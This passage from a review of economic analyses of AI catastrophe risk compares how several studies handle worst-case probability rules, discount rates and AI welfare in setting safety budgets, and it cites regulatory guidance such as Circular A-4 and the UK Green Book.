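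The guarantee covers what the firm might learn and want, but the regulator still needs an initial probability that the technology is harmful, a discount rate and a value for each outcome. Two regulators who disagreed about how much future people matter could both follow the theorem and set very different speed limits. Gan's guarantee covers a different unknown, the productivity of safety research, and assumes that developers obey the rules.

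Lashkari suggests applying worst-case reasoning to the probability of catastrophe, so that society chooses the action with the best expected result under the most pessimistic credible probability. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, the two groups put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 percent and 20 percent. If those are the limits of what is credible, the rule uses 20 percent. It then favors going ahead for someone who ignores future people, whose cutoff is 44 percent, but not for someone who values future people at 10 times A1, whose cutoff is 4 percent. The rule avoids having to average the forecasts, but one extreme forecast can determine the decision, so the disagreement becomes one about which forecasts are credible.

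### Official guidance and what AI studies disclose

Official guidance already includes several of these methods. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 calls for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more. It suggests break-even analysis when agencies cannot quantify an important benefit. The UK Treasury's Green Book recommends sensitivity analysis and uses the term "switching values" for break-even values. Both documents mainly concern ordinary rules and projects, so they offer little help with decisions that could determine whether later generations exist or whether AI systems replace them.

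For those decisions, readers also need to know at least whose welfare counts, how quickly later welfare loses value, and what value an AI civilization would have.

| Study | Whose welfare counts | Yearly discount rate | Welfare of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* | Living and future people, added together | 2% on total welfare, with a lower rate as a test | No term for it |
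| Jones, safety budgets | Living people, with one future generation as a test | 1% | No term for it |
| Bostrom | Living people only, as the paper states | 0%, 1.5%, 3% and 5% | Explicitly set aside |
| Shulman and Thornley | Living Americans in the main calculation | 7%, with 3% as an alternative | Not among the benefits counted |
| Gan | No total; risk and lost services reported separately | 3% on services | No term for it |
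| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Left to whoever applies the model | Left open | No term for it |

The studies are mostly clear about the first two items. They are weakest on the last column, and only Bostrom tells readers that he has left AI welfare out. Barnett discusses AI welfare at length, but in essays that don't calculate a cutoff or a budget.

Leaving out AI welfare affects the result once a calculation includes future people. Jones's budget is 29.5 percent of GDP when one future generation is included, but this assumes that nothing of value would replace that generation. If a catastrophe left an AI civilization worth half as much as that generation, the same equation would give about 25 percent. An equally valuable AI civilization would bring the budget back to 15.8 percent, the same as when the future generation is not counted.
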